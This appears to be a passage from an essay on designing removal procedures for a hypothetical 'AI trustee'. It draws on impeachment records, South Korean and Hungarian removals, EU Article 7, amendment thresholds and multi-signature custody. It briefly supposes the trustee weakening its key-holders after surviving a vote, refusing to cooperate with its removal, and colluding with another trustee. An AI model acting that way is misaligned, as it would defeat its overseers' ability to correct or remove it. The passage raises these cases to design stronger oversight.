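*The Federalist 66* argues that dividing the roles of accuser and judge between two chambers keeps accusers from judging their own accusation and stops a faction that controls one chamber from convicting alone. Hamilton thought the two-thirds rule for conviction then gave the innocent all the security they could want. Critics objected that senators would be lenient towards officers whose appointments they had confirmed. They also pointed out that if a president betrayed the country through a treaty, the judges would include the senators who had approved it.

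Hamilton dismissed the worry about appointments, since senators only accept or reject the president's choice. But he conceded that nobody could expect two thirds of the Senate to try themselves over a treaty. He wrote that the public would have to rely on the careful selection of senators and on their willingness to sacrifice the ringleaders. An AI trustee's key-holders could be in the same position if they had approved, or profited from, the decisions that led to the accusation.

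### Twenty-two impeachments in the United States

USAFacts counts 22 impeachments of 21 people between 1797 and November 2026 (*How many Americans have been impeached?*). The House of Representatives records the outcomes in its *List of Individuals Impeached by the House of Representatives*.

| Office | Impeachments | Convictions | Resignations before a verdict | Acquittals | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
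| Judges | 15 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Presidents | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cabinet members | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Senators | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Eleven of the fifteen judges left office because of a conviction or a resignation, while none of the other seven cases ended in conviction. Even the successful cases were often slow. Based on the dates in the House's list, the eight convictions took between 46 and 443 days from the House's vote to the end of the trial, with a median of about six months. Harry Claiborne remained a judge after an ordinary court found him guilty of a crime, until the House impeached him and the Senate convicted him in 1986. The impeachment charges included staying on the bench after his criminal conviction.

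The contrast between judges and presidents probably has more to do with politics than with guilt. The four judges the Senate has convicted since 1980 faced charges such as perjury, bribery or tax evasion, which senators could check against evidence, and no party depended on keeping them in office. A president leads a party, and loyalty to that party can influence both chambers at once. An AI trustee would have no such party, but the stakes of removing it would be closer to those of removing a president than a judge.

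The Senate's acquittals of presidents were not necessarily mistakes. *Presidents Who Have Been Impeached* notes that a simple majority of senators voted to convict both Andrew Johnson and Donald Trump. In 1868 the Senate voted 35 to 19 against Johnson, one vote short of two thirds. The main charge was that he had dismissed his secretary of war in breach of the Tenure of Office Act, which the Supreme Court concluded in 1926 had been unconstitutional. A majority rule would therefore have removed a president largely for breaking an invalid law. In 2021, after Trump had left office, the Senate voted 57 to 43 against him on a charge of inciting insurrection. People still disagree about whether his acquittal was a mistake.

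The totals also exclude cases that ended early. Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 before the House had finished its proceedings, so he is not among the 22, though the threat of impeachment clearly helped to remove him. The totals also leave out accusations that the House refused to make. *House Republicans Block Hegseth Impeachment, but Democrats Could Revive Effort in 2027* (Popli, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the House voted 211 to 204 to block eight articles of impeachment against Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth over military operations in Iran, Venezuela and Yemen. Thomas Massie, a Republican, had brought them against a member of his own party's administration. Democrats had just won both chambers and will take control in January 2027, so the House may then make an accusation that it refused two months earlier, even if the evidence has not changed.

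A simple majority in one chamber is thus a weak filter on accusations, and some accusers do not expect to win at trial. In September 2026 the House rejected one such attempt, by Rep. Al Green (CBS News, *House kills Rep. Al Green's resolution to impeach Trump*). Green introduced another in early December. In *Impeaching President Donald J. Trump for high crimes and misdemeanors*, he argues that the House may impeach without evidence that two thirds of the Senate will convict. If so, impeachment can serve as a public reprimand. Key-holders over an AI trustee might use accusations the same way, which would take up a good trustee's time and damage its reputation even if they never came close to removing it.

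### South Korea gives the verdict to a court

South Korea has a court decide impeachments, an arrangement Hamilton rejected. A majority of the National Assembly can propose to impeach a president, and two thirds of its members must approve. The president then immediately loses all powers, and the prime minister takes over while the Constitutional Court decides the case. At least six of the court's nine judges must uphold the impeachment, and they have 180 days to decide (Hwang, 2004, *The Impeachment of President Roh*).

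The Assembly has impeached three presidents since the country became a democracy in 1987.

| President | Assembly's vote | Court's decision | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roh Moo-hyun | 193–2, 12 March 2004 | Reinstatement, 14 May 2004 | 63 |
| Park Geun-hye | 234–56, 9 December 2016 | Removal by 8–0, 10 March 2017 | 91 |
| Yoon Suk Yeol | 204–85, 14 December 2024 | Removal by 8–0, 4 April 2025 | 111 |

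Roh's case began with remarks in support of his party before an election. The court agreed that he had broken the law but reinstated him because, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *South Korean President Roh Is Reinstated*, his offences were minor. It held that a violation justifies removal only if it is grave and removal is needed to repair the damage to the constitutional order. Kim, who works at the court, describes this in *Korean Constitutional Court and Constitutionalism in Political Dynamics* as a strategic move. It let the judges agree with the Assembly about the facts without removing the president.

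According to the same judgment, the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Impeachment of the President (Roh Moo-hyun) Case* (2004), the principle of due process does not apply directly to the Assembly's part of the proceeding. An accusation can therefore be quick and political, because the accused gets a full trial later, before people who did not make the accusation.

Park lost office after the public learned that she had let Choi Soon-sil, a friend who held no public office, influence government business, and that Choi had extorted money from large companies. The court rejected most of the Assembly's seven charges, including one about her response to a ferry disaster that killed hundreds of schoolchildren. It upheld three and found them serious enough to remove her.

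Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024. Four days later, a first attempt to impeach him failed because most of his party walked out and only 195 of the required 200 members voted. A week after that, 204 members voted to impeach him. The opposition held 192 seats, so at least twelve of those votes came from Yoon's own side. The judges ruled unanimously to remove him 111 days later (The Korea Times, 2025). I-CONnect, a constitutional law blog, noted that some judges wrote separately about procedure but none dissented on the merits. The presidential office lowered its flag twenty minutes after the decision. Such compliance depends on officials accepting the ruling, and an AI trustee's engineers would likewise have to accept a ruling to remove it.

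Hong translated the judgment into English because of its legal and political significance (*South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). One advantage of a court over a voting chamber is that it gives detailed public reasons. If a body must explain which charges it accepts and why, others can check whether the evidence supports its decision.

These cases count against Hamilton's fear that judges would lack courage or credibility, but they are not a hard test of it. Roh's party won a parliamentary majority in April 2004, while his case was pending, so the court sided with the voters against an outgoing Assembly when it reinstated him. Huge crowds had demanded Park's removal, and some of Yoon's own party had turned against him. The court has not yet removed a popular president, or reinstated one whom both the Assembly and the public wanted removed.

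### How an empty seat can disable a key

The Korean rule requires six votes to remove a president, however many of the court's nine seats are filled. Each vacancy therefore has the same effect as a vote to keep the president. It takes four votes to block a removal when all nine judges are in office but only one when there are six, and a court of five cannot remove anyone.

As in the earlier example with three bodies, the last column of this table uses the assumption that each judge independently finds against a bad officeholder with probability 0.8.

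| Judges in office | Refusals that stop a removal | Chance of removing a bad president |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.26 |

Judges on one court hear the same evidence and discuss it, so they are not independent, and the real effect is probably smaller. But someone who wants to protect an officeholder can do so by leaving a judge's seat empty, without having to persuade or bribe a judge.

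Three judges retired from South Korea's Constitutional Court in October 2024, and the parties could not agree on their successors. The law requires seven judges to hear a case, so the remaining six suspended that rule to keep working. But they could not suspend the requirement of six votes to remove an official, so when the Assembly impeached President Yoon in December, one dissent would have returned him to power.

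The Assembly then chose three new judges, but a president has to appoint them formally. Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, was acting president, and he refused to appoint them until the parties reached agreement. The Assembly impeached Han too, on 27 December. His replacement, Choi Sang-mok, appointed two of the three on 31 December, bringing the court to eight judges. In February 2025 the court ruled that Choi's refusal to appoint the third had infringed the Assembly's rights, but the seat was still empty when the court removed Yoon. Two more judges were due to retire two weeks after Yoon's removal, which would have left six again.

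The vacancies did not affect the outcome, because all eight judges voted for removal. But they exposed a flaw in the design, which let members of the accused president's own government decide how many judges would try him. Park's case had a milder form of the same problem. One judge's term had run out in January 2017, and another's was to end three days after the ruling.

Taiwan's Constitutional Court has fifteen seats and gives the final verdict when the legislature impeaches a president. By late 2024 only eight judges remained in office. That December the opposition majority in the legislature passed a law requiring at least ten judges to hear a case, and it rejected all seven of President Lai Ching-te's nominees. It rejected another set of nominees in July 2025. The court could not reach the new quorum, so it largely stopped giving judgments.

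In December 2025 five of the eight judges declared the quorum law unconstitutional. The other three refused to take part, arguing that five judges could not lawfully decide the case, so the dispute moved to whether the ruling was valid. Later that month the opposition began proceedings to impeach Lai. It held just over half of the 113 seats but needed 76 votes to send the case to the court, so it could not succeed without votes from Lai's own party. Even with those votes, the case would have gone to the same court that the opposition had tried to stop from sitting.

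Counting only the members who take part avoids the Korean problem, because vacancies and absences don't protect the accused. The US Senate counts its two thirds this way, so conviction takes 67 votes if all 100 senators attend and 60 if only 90 do. But if an AI trustee's removal depended on a share of sitting judges, an outsider could try to empty the seats of judges who favoured the trustee and win over the few who were left. A safer rule would keep each member in office until a successor arrives, so that delaying an appointment wouldn't leave a seat empty. Someone could still use a delay to keep a friendly member in office, but that does less damage than preventing the whole court from acting.

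### Peru and Paraguay

Peru shows what can happen when one body can remove a president alone. The constitution allowed the one-chamber Congress to declare the presidency vacant for "permanent moral incapacity", a phrase it did not define. Congress needed a two-thirds vote, or 87 of its 130 members, and there was no separate accuser or judge. Five presidents left office early in less than eight years. Pedro Pablo Kuczynski, who became president in 2016, resigned in March 2018, the day before a vote he expected to lose. Congress removed Martín Vizcarra in November 2020, and his successor, Manuel Merino, resigned after five days of protests. Congress removed Pedro Castillo in December 2022, hours after he had tried to dissolve it, and Dina Boluarte in October 2025.

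The two-thirds requirement was not hard to meet in Peru's Congress, which had many small parties with little loyalty to the president. A supermajority rule within one body protects an officeholder only while about a third of its members have a reason to oppose removal. Some of the removals may have been justified. Castillo's attempt to close Congress was a strong reason to remove him, and a slower process would have given him more time to succeed.

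Peru's Congress passed a reform in 2024 that brings back a Senate from 2026. A second chamber can help in a removal only if its separate consent is necessary, and even then the gain may be small, as Paraguay's experience suggests. Paraguay requires two thirds of the deputies present to accuse a president and two thirds of all senators to remove one. On paper this is stricter than the American rule, which lets a simple majority accuse. On 21 June 2012 the deputies voted 76 to 1 to impeach President Fernando Lugo for poor performance in office, after a clash over land in which seventeen people died. The next day he had two hours to present his defence before the Senate removed him by 39 votes to 4.

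The same parties sat in both chambers, and they had turned against Lugo together. The Liberal Party, his largest ally, left his cabinet just before the vote, and his vice-president, a Liberal, succeeded him. Neighbouring governments called his removal an institutional coup, and two regional organisations suspended Paraguay until the 2013 elections. A minimum time between accusation and verdict would at least have given Lugo a proper hearing.

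The succession rule mattered too, because the party that helped to remove Lugo gained the presidency by doing so. In South Korea, voters choose the next president within sixty days of a removal, so the Assembly's majority cannot install its own candidate. Of the 69 presidential and semi-presidential constitutions with a rule on succession after removal, 51 provide for early elections, while in the rest a vice-president or another official completes the term. An AI trustee has no electorate, so its successor would have to be named in advance to prevent the bodies that remove it from installing their own choice.

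### What 28 years of attempts looked like

Between 1990 and 2018, legislators in 61 countries made at least 210 proposals to remove a total of 128 heads of state. Legislatures passed 22 impeachment votes, and ten directly elected presidents lost office in cases that involved impeachment, roughly one for every twenty proposals. In the successful cases, the president's opponents usually controlled the legislature and some of the president's own party sided with them. *Impeachment in Comparative Perspective* (2024) points out that nearly all countries set the procedure in the constitution rather than in ordinary law, which makes it harder for a temporary majority to change.

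Many of these procedures involve more than a legislature. In a survey of 194 constitutions as they stood in 2017, a court or constitutional council was the most common body to approve a removal, with 61 cases, ahead of lower houses with 50. Twelve constitutions gave the final decision to voters in a referendum. In Austria, if the legislature calls a referendum to remove the president and the voters refuse, the members of the chamber that approved it lose their seats. A charter for an AI trustee could similarly penalize key-holders for failed accusations, although this would also discourage justified ones.

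Presidents and legislators have also found ways around the rules. In 1991, members of President Premadasa's own party in Sri Lanka backed a motion to impeach him. He expelled them from the party, and under the constitution they lost their seats in parliament. Boris Yeltsin in Russia and Alberto Fujimori in Peru each dissolved a hostile legislature. An accused AI trustee should therefore have no power over the membership, funding or survival of its key-holders.

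Accusers also avoid high thresholds. In 1997 the opponents of Ecuador's President Abdalá Bucaram lacked the two-thirds vote in Congress that impeachment required. They instead voted 44 to 34 to declare him mentally incapacitated, which took only a simple majority, though nobody had a serious medical case against him. If a charter lets a smaller group dismiss a trustee for illness, that group's agreement is enough to remove the trustee, whatever the misconduct clause requires.

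Honduras had the opposite problem. Until 2013 only the Supreme Court could remove a president, and only through a criminal conviction. Congress turned against President Manuel Zelaya in 2009 but had no legal power to dismiss him, and soldiers flew him out of the country. The lack of a usable procedure does not excuse the expulsion and may not have been its main cause. Still, people who cannot remove an officeholder lawfully may try to do so by force, which for an AI system could mean seizing data centres.

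### What followed, and how far the comparison goes

The figures give little support to the common fear that removing a leader in mid-term damages the political system. The Polity index scores countries from −10 (complete autocracy) to +10 (complete democracy), and by convention 6 or more counts as a full democracy. From two years before each of the ten removals to two years after, the score stayed the same in six cases, rose in two and fell in two. All ten countries scored at least 6 afterwards. The largest change was Peru's rise from 1 to 9 after Fujimori's removal in 2000, which was part of a wider return to democracy and so cannot explain the whole rise.

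Failed attempts rarely preceded a collapse either. Of at least twenty formal attempts that fell short of the required vote, only one, in the Central African Republic in 2002, came before a large drop, from 5 to −1.

Ten removals are too few to estimate small effects, and the index measures the state of a country's democracy, not whether a particular decision was right. Paraguay's score rose one point after Lugo's two-day trial, although the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights called its speed unacceptable. The data include no count of wrongful removals or retentions, because that would require agreement about which presidents deserved to be removed.

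Comparing countries also cannot show how much a stricter rule changes the outcome. Countries that demand more serious grounds for removal also tend to have more difficult procedures, so it is hard to separate the two effects. A country with strong courts and stable parties may choose a strict rule but have few crises for reasons other than the rule. Ohnesorge's *Comparing Impeachment Regimes* argues that neither law nor politics alone explains how impeachment works. Peru's Congress and the US Senate both need a two-thirds vote to remove a president, but Peru's Congress has removed several and the Senate has never removed one.

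The rule also affects how officeholders behave before anyone accuses them. A lack of impeachment cases may mean that a credible threat of removal prevented misconduct, or that a captured legislature never brought a case. Russia had thirteen attempts to impeach its president in the 1990s and none in the years after Vladimir Putin came to power. A long period without attempts to remove an AI trustee could likewise mean either that the threat of removal worked or that the bodies responsible for removal had been captured.

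Most presidents have fixed terms, so when impeachment fails, the country has to wait a few years at most for a lawful chance to replace them, provided that elections stay free. An AI trustee without a fixed term could stay indefinitely after a failed removal, so a similarly low rate of successful removals would be much more worrying.

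## What do constitutional amendment rules show about high thresholds?

Most countries have tried to amend their constitutions, often many times, but few have tried to impeach a president. Amendment rules also tend to set higher thresholds than impeachment rules, so amendment attempts provide much more evidence about what a high threshold blocks and whom it protects.

### Article V and the thirteen smallest states

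Under Article V of the US Constitution, Congress can propose an amendment if two thirds of the members voting in each house approve it, and three quarters of the states must then ratify it. The states can also demand a convention to propose amendments, but the required 34 have never done so. States ratify through their legislatures or through special conventions, whichever Congress chooses. With 50 states, ratification takes 38, so 13 can block an amendment.

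Blocking is a little easier than this suggests. Every state legislature except Nebraska's has two chambers, and both must approve an amendment. Ratification by legislatures therefore requires approval from at least 75 chambers, while a refusal by one chamber in each of 13 states can stop it.

At the 2020 census, the 13 least populous states had 14.6 million people, or 4.4% of the population of the 50 states. In principle, they could block an amendment that all the other states wanted, though this coalition would be unusual, since it includes Vermont and Hawaii as well as Wyoming and Idaho. The 38 states needed to ratify an amendment could also represent a minority of the people, because the 38 least populous have only about 40% of the population. If groups of states had to agree to remove an AI trustee, the number of people behind a removal could vary just as widely.

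Members of Congress have introduced roughly 12,000 proposed amendments since 1789. Congress has sent 33 of them to the states, which have ratified 27. The three-quarters rule probably has much of its effect before any state votes, because Congress has little reason to propose an amendment that it expects the states to reject. The 82% ratification rate therefore probably understates the rule's effect. A demanding final key-holder could similarly discourage accusers from starting a removal.

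Article V does not mention how long a state's consent lasts or whether the state can withdraw it. In 1992 the states completed the ratification of an amendment on congressional pay that Congress had proposed in 1789. The Equal Rights Amendment, which Congress proposed in 1972, had 35 ratifications by 1977, but five of those states then voted to withdraw theirs. Three more states ratified it between 2017 and 2020, long after the deadline Congress had set. Supporters count the required 38 states and consider it part of the Constitution, but in December 2024 the Archivist of the United States, who publishes new amendments, declined to publish it. A removal charter should specify how long each body's consent lasts and whether the body can withdraw it, or a trustee and its accusers could dispute whether the trustee has been removed.

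### Counting the same people twice

Some countries require a *double majority*, which counts the same ballots in two ways. A change to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of all voters and a majority of the cantons, the regions that make up the country. A canton's vote follows the majority of its voters. Twenty cantons have one vote each and six have half a vote, so a proposal needs 12 of the 23 canton votes. In Australia, Parliament first passes the proposed change, which then needs a majority of voters nationally and in at least four of the six states.

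Australians had voted on 45 proposed constitutional amendments by the end of 2023 and had passed eight, or 18%. Thirteen won a national majority, but five of those failed because they did not also win majorities in most of the states. One of the five, a 1977 proposal to hold elections for both houses of Parliament at the same time, won 62% of the national vote but a majority in only three states. The other 32 failed proposals did not win a national majority, so they would have failed even without the state requirement.

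Swiss voters have accepted about three quarters of the amendments their parliament proposed, but only about a tenth of those that citizens proposed by collecting signatures. Both kinds need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, so the threshold can't explain the difference. Parliament negotiates its proposals with parties and interest groups beforehand, while citizens often start an initiative because parliament has refused what they want. By 2020 the cantons had blocked about ten proposals that most voters supported.

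The second count stops a few populous regions from deciding for everyone, which matters in Australia because more than half the people live in New South Wales and Victoria. The second count gives much less protection against a mistake or a misleading campaign, because whatever persuades voters affects both totals. Requiring a citizens' panel and a group of elected governments to agree before removing an AI trustee would have the same weakness if both drew on public opinion in the same countries.

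### Calhoun and the veto for every interest

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former vice-president, made the most systematic case for giving each major group in society its own veto. *A Disquisition on Government*, published posthumously in 1851, starts from the claim that people feel their own interests more strongly than other people's, so those who hold power will tend to abuse it. Elections make rulers answer to the majority, but the majority can still tax everyone else for its own benefit. Written limits on power do little to prevent this, because the majority also controls the government that interprets them. Calhoun concluded that the minority needs the power to stop the government, and he proposed a *concurrent majority*, under which the government can act only with the separate consent of each major interest.

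Calhoun expected critics to reply that nothing would get done. He answered that groups would compromise because paralysis would hurt them all, and he pointed to juries, where twelve people usually agree. But Calhoun's groups differ from juries because they have a large stake in every decision and nobody can replace them. Jurors should have no stake in the verdict, and if they cannot agree, the court can retry the case before a new jury.

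He also cited Poland, where a single deputy could block the decisions of parliament, as evidence that government by unanimous consent could last. Poland is a better example of how cheaply outsiders can capture a body when they need only one member to block its decisions. Foreign governments bribed deputies to break up parliamentary sessions and prevent reform, and between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the whole country among themselves.

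Calhoun wanted to protect slaveholding, which he described to the Senate in 1837 as "a positive good". By his own reasoning, enslaved people most needed a veto. They made up about 58% of South Carolina's population in 1850 but had no vote of any kind. Critics of the concurrent majority usually object that it gives a minority a permanent veto, which goes further than the general bias of high thresholds towards the status quo. The minorities who get the veto are those already powerful enough to demand one, and they can use it to keep what they have taken from others.

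Article V gave slaveholders much of the protection Calhoun wanted. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states allowed slavery, and nine states were enough to block an amendment. The country abolished slavery by amendment only in December 1865, after a civil war. Eight of the 27 states whose ratifications met the threshold had belonged to the Confederacy, and their new governments were under heavy federal pressure to agree.

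The designers of a multi-key rule have to decide which interests deserve a key. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, gives blocking power to groups of states defined partly by their economic interests. Under a unanimity rule, a government or company with a key could keep an AI trustee in office because it profits from the trustee's decisions, even if everyone harmed by those decisions wanted the trustee removed.

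### Do stricter rules reduce the number of amendments?

Strict rules may explain the American and Australian figures, but a country may also rarely amend its constitution because few people want to change it. Political scientists have compared many countries to separate these explanations, and they disagree about how much the rules matter.

Donald Lutz's *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994) was the first influential attempt to measure how difficult constitutions are to amend. Lutz scored the difficulty of each step in an amendment procedure, based on the experience of the American states, and added up the scores for each of about thirty countries. He then compared the totals with the number of amendments per year. Countries amended their constitutions less often when the procedure was more difficult, and more often when the constitution was longer. The United States had one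 of the highest difficulty scores. Some countries did not fit the pattern. Switzerland scored slightly higher than Australia, although it amends its constitution far more often.

Tom Ginsburg and James Melton took up such anomalies in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015). They argued that existing measures of difficulty were unreliable and that "amendment culture", a country's shared attitudes about whether changing the constitution is desirable, matters more. Nobody can observe these attitudes directly, so they used the amendment rate of a country's previous constitution as a proxy. It predicted the current constitution's amendment rate better than the formal rules did. Japan fits their argument because its rule is less demanding than Article V, yet its constitution went unamended for the first 75 years.

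However, their measure of culture has a weakness. A country that often amended its previous constitution may have had an easy amendment rule and kept a similar one in the new constitution. Some of the effect they attribute to culture could then come from the rules.

George Tsebelis defended the importance of amendment rules in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022). He built a new index from the bodies that must consent to an amendment and the majorities each one needs, and applied it to about ninety democracies. Amendments were consistently rare in countries with strict rules, while some countries with easy rules amended often and others hardly ever. Strict rules limit the number of amendments regardless of what people want, but under easy rules the number depends on politics and habit.

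Tsebelis's pattern fits both the Australian and the Japanese records, and it is the more useful result for a removal rule. It suggests that lowering the threshold would not by itself lead to many dismissals, because the key-holders would still have to want them, but that a very high threshold would keep dismissals rare even when many were justified. Ginsburg and Melton's argument is a reason for caution about any prediction. No habits have formed around a new charter, so how the key-holders treat the first few accusations may matter as much as the number of keys.

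### Hungary's single key

Hungary shows how little a supermajority rule protects a constitution when only one body has to vote. In 2010 its parliament had one chamber, and two thirds of the members could change any part of the constitution. That April, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its smaller ally won 52.7% of the party-list vote, according to official results published by the OSCE, which observes elections. The electoral system favoured the largest party and gave them 263 of the 386 seats, or 68.1%, five more than they needed for two thirds (Levy, 2010, *The FIDESZ wins the 2/3 majority in the Hungarian Parliament*).

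Fidesz wrote a new constitution and put its supporters in posts that would outlast its time in government. Bánkuti and Scheppele's *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* describes how the party left few limits on its own power while its appointees gained vetoes over later governments. Freedom House (2013) warned that many of these appointees had nine-year terms. One was the prosecutor general, Péter Polt. Index's *Parliament elects Tünde Handó to the Constitutional Court and reelects Prosecutor General* (2019) records that parliament gave him a second nine-year term on the same day it elected another official, Tünde Handó, to the Constitutional Court for twelve years. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, pointed out that the head of the State Audit Office also had a twelve-year term and sat on a council that could veto the national budget. Gizińska's *Amending Hungary's Constitution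 to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (2026) reports that the constitution also required a two-thirds vote to change laws in about 35 areas, including taxation and family policy.

In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz. BTA's *Tisza Party Wins Hungary Election with Constitutional Majority* (2026) reports a near-final count that gave Tisza 53.65% of the list vote and 138 of 199 seats, above the 133 needed for a two-thirds majority. Magyar asked eight officeholders, including the president and the heads of the main courts, to resign by 31 May. Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026) reports that none did.

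Removing Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, ordinarily required the consent of both Parliament and the Constitutional Court. But the Centre for European Reform (2026) observed just after the election that Tisza could avoid the court by changing the constitution. Parliament did so on 13 July by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). The amendment ended Sulyok's term, and its new retirement age forced out four of the fifteen constitutional judges.

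| Office | Term when appointed | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President (Sulyok) | 2024 to March 2029 | Amendment ended his term in July |
| Constitutional Court president (Polt, from 2025) | 12 years as a judge | New retirement age of 70 ended his term |
| Prosecutor general (Nagy) | Nine years from June 2025 | Resigned with effect from 25 August |
| President of the Kúria, the supreme court | Nine years | Still in office in early August |

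Gábor Bálint Nagy, the prosecutor general, left after Magyar repeatedly called on him to go. Insight Hungary's *Sulyok signs law ending his term in office* (2026) quotes Nagy complaining of attacks that went far beyond acceptable debate.

Sulyok had tried to find a second body that could stop his removal. In June he asked the Constitutional Court whether an amendment could end an official's term. Seven of its fifteen judges withdrew, and Daily News Hungary reported that this left the court below its quorum of ten. He also asked the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law. Its opinion could not block his removal, but *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026) says the government should have considered asking for an opinion itself. *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg, 2026)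 reports that the Commission expects to adopt its opinion on 11–12 December 2026, nearly five months after Sulyok left office.

Parliament chose András Baka as successor. His own term as head of the Supreme Court had ended early under Orbán's judicial reforms, according to Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026). Fidesz had written that dismissal into the constitution too. Nóra Chronowski discusses this precedent in *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Hungary over the dismissal.

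Chronowski still defends Sulyok's removal as an exceptional step towards restoring the rule of law, because Sulyok had silently approved earlier amendments that restricted rights. Fazekas and colleagues agree that there was a case for removing him but criticise the five-day public consultation and the lack of reasons. Gizińska warns that any later government with two thirds of the seats could do the same to its opponents. Whether or not Sulyok deserved to go, the requirement for the court's separate consent could not protect him once Parliament could rewrite that rule alone. The protection also depended entirely on whether Tisza reached the two-thirds threshold, since with 132 seats Tisza alone could not have removed any of these people by amendment.

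An AI trustee's charter could have the same loophole. If dismissing the trustee requires four of five bodies to agree, but a company's board can amend the charter on its own, the board can rewrite the removal clause and decide the matter alone. Changing that clause should be at least as hard as removing the trustee.

Sulyok also had to sign the amendment that dismissed him. A month before the vote, Tímea Drinóczi warned in Verfassungsblog's *The Removal of Key Office Holders* (2026) that he and the Constitutional Court could send the amendment back and forth indefinitely. Sulyok signed, saying the constitution gave him no lawful way to refuse. An AI trustee might refuse even without lawful grounds, so no step in its removal should require its signature or cooperation.

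The plan for the Kúria's president shows the opposite danger. Fazekas and colleagues expected the detailed rules to let Parliament dismiss the president only if two thirds of the judges who vote support it. If 60% did, the president would stay in charge of the court system despite a majority vote for dismissal.

### Two accused members can protect each other

The European Union can suspend a member state's voting rights under Article 7 of its founding treaty. First, four fifths of the other governments (21 of 26) may declare a clear risk that the state will seriously breach the Union's values, so six can block the declaration. Next, the leaders of all the other member states must agree that the breach is serious and persistent, so any one of them can block that finding. Only after that can a qualified majority, a weighted vote well short of unanimity, suspend the state's rights. The European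 Parliament must also consent to both findings.

The accused state has no vote in its own case, but two accused states can protect each other. The European Commission began proceedings against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament began them against Hungary in September 2018. Each government promised to veto sanctions against the other. Neither case reached the stage that requires a unanimous vote, and the Commission closed the case against Poland in 2024, after Polish voters had replaced their government. By then Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, had promised to protect Hungary. A single veto can block sanctions, so an accused government that loses its protector needs to find only one more.

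Kim Lane Scheppele suggested in 2016 that the Union could accuse both governments together and exclude both from voting. The treaty does not clearly allow this, and it would be dangerous as a general rule, because accusers could stop an ally of the accused from voting by accusing the ally too. If AI trustees voted on one another's dismissal, two guilty trustees could protect each other under the ordinary rule, and a majority could use Scheppele's rule to remove its opponents. Giving the decision to outside key-holders avoids both problems, provided the outsiders are not also accused.

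The European Union had more success with a milder penalty that needed fewer votes. In December 2022 member governments suspended about €6.3 billion of funding for Hungary over concerns about corruption and the rule of law. The decision required only a qualified majority, so Hungary could not block it with the help of a single ally.

### Keeping a rule and keeping a person

A reasonable argument for high amendment thresholds is that people can plan their lives around rules that seldom change. When an amendment fails, the old text remains, but courts can reinterpret it, legislatures can pass ordinary laws that achieve some of the same ends, and supporters can try again. For example, after Congress proposed the Equal Rights Amendment, the Supreme Court struck down many laws that discriminated by sex, relying on a clause that had been in the Constitution since 1868.

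When a removal fails, the person who stays can still act. An AI trustee who survived a vote would know which key-holders to weaken before the next one, and a delay that does little harm to a constitution would give the trustee time to do this. The officials Fidesz appointed were worth entrenching because they could keep making decisions after the party lost power.

A charter can set different thresholds for changing an AI trustee's purpose and for dismissing the trustee. Near-unanimity may suit changes to a purpose such as the duty to act for all humanity, because keeping the old purpose for another year is usually safe. It suits dismissal much less well, because the accused trustee would control the system during that year.

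## What does multi-signature custody of digital assets show?

In multi-signature custody, software counts the consents and carries out the decision itself, whereas an impeachment or a constitutional amendment takes effect only if officials accept the result. Some of these systems hold billions of dollars, so thieves attack them constantly, and there is a long record of how shared control fails under attack.

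### How several signatures control one wallet

The owner of some bitcoin holds a secret number, the *private key*. Software uses it to produce a *digital signature* on an instruction such as "pay Maria two coins". Anyone can check the signature with a matching *public key*, which does not reveal the private key. Changing a single character of the instruction makes the signature invalid, so nobody can reuse it for a different payment.

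An ordinary wallet needs only one valid signature to make a payment. A k-of-n wallet (usually written m-of-n) lists n public keys and the number k. The computers that maintain the *blockchain*, the shared record of payments, check the signatures against this list and reject any payment with fewer than k valid ones. Keyholders can sign on different days and in different countries without showing one another their private keys.

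Another approach splits a single secret into pieces. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). The method relies on the fact that it takes at least two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random number, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. The shares are the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. If the first and third holders pool their shares, they can see that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step. They then subtract 4 from 11 to get the height at x = 0, which is 7.

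The first holder alone knows only that the line has height 11 at x = 1. That could still narrow down the secret, which must be below 11 if the line slopes upwards. Real systems avoid this by letting numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 13 hours, numbered 0 to 12, the shares become 11, 2 and 6. Each of the 13 possible secrets then fits the first holder's share with exactly one slope, so the share reveals nothing about the secret. For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. LibreTexts' *Shamir Secret Sharing* gives the general rule that a threshold of k requires a curve of degree k − 1.

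Shamir had in mind "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who must cooperate. Like Buchanan and Tullock, he warned against giving each of them a veto.

With his method, someone has to reassemble the secret to use it and could then keep a copy. *Threshold signatures* avoid this. Each holder's device uses its share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into one valid signature without any device ever holding the whole key. The Block's *MPC Wallet* describes a consumer version with three shares, two of which are needed to sign. The combined signature usually looks like one person's, so outsiders cannot tell who took part. Separate signatures would be better for removing an AI trustee, because the public should be able to see which bodies agreed.

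### Rules that mix different kinds of holder

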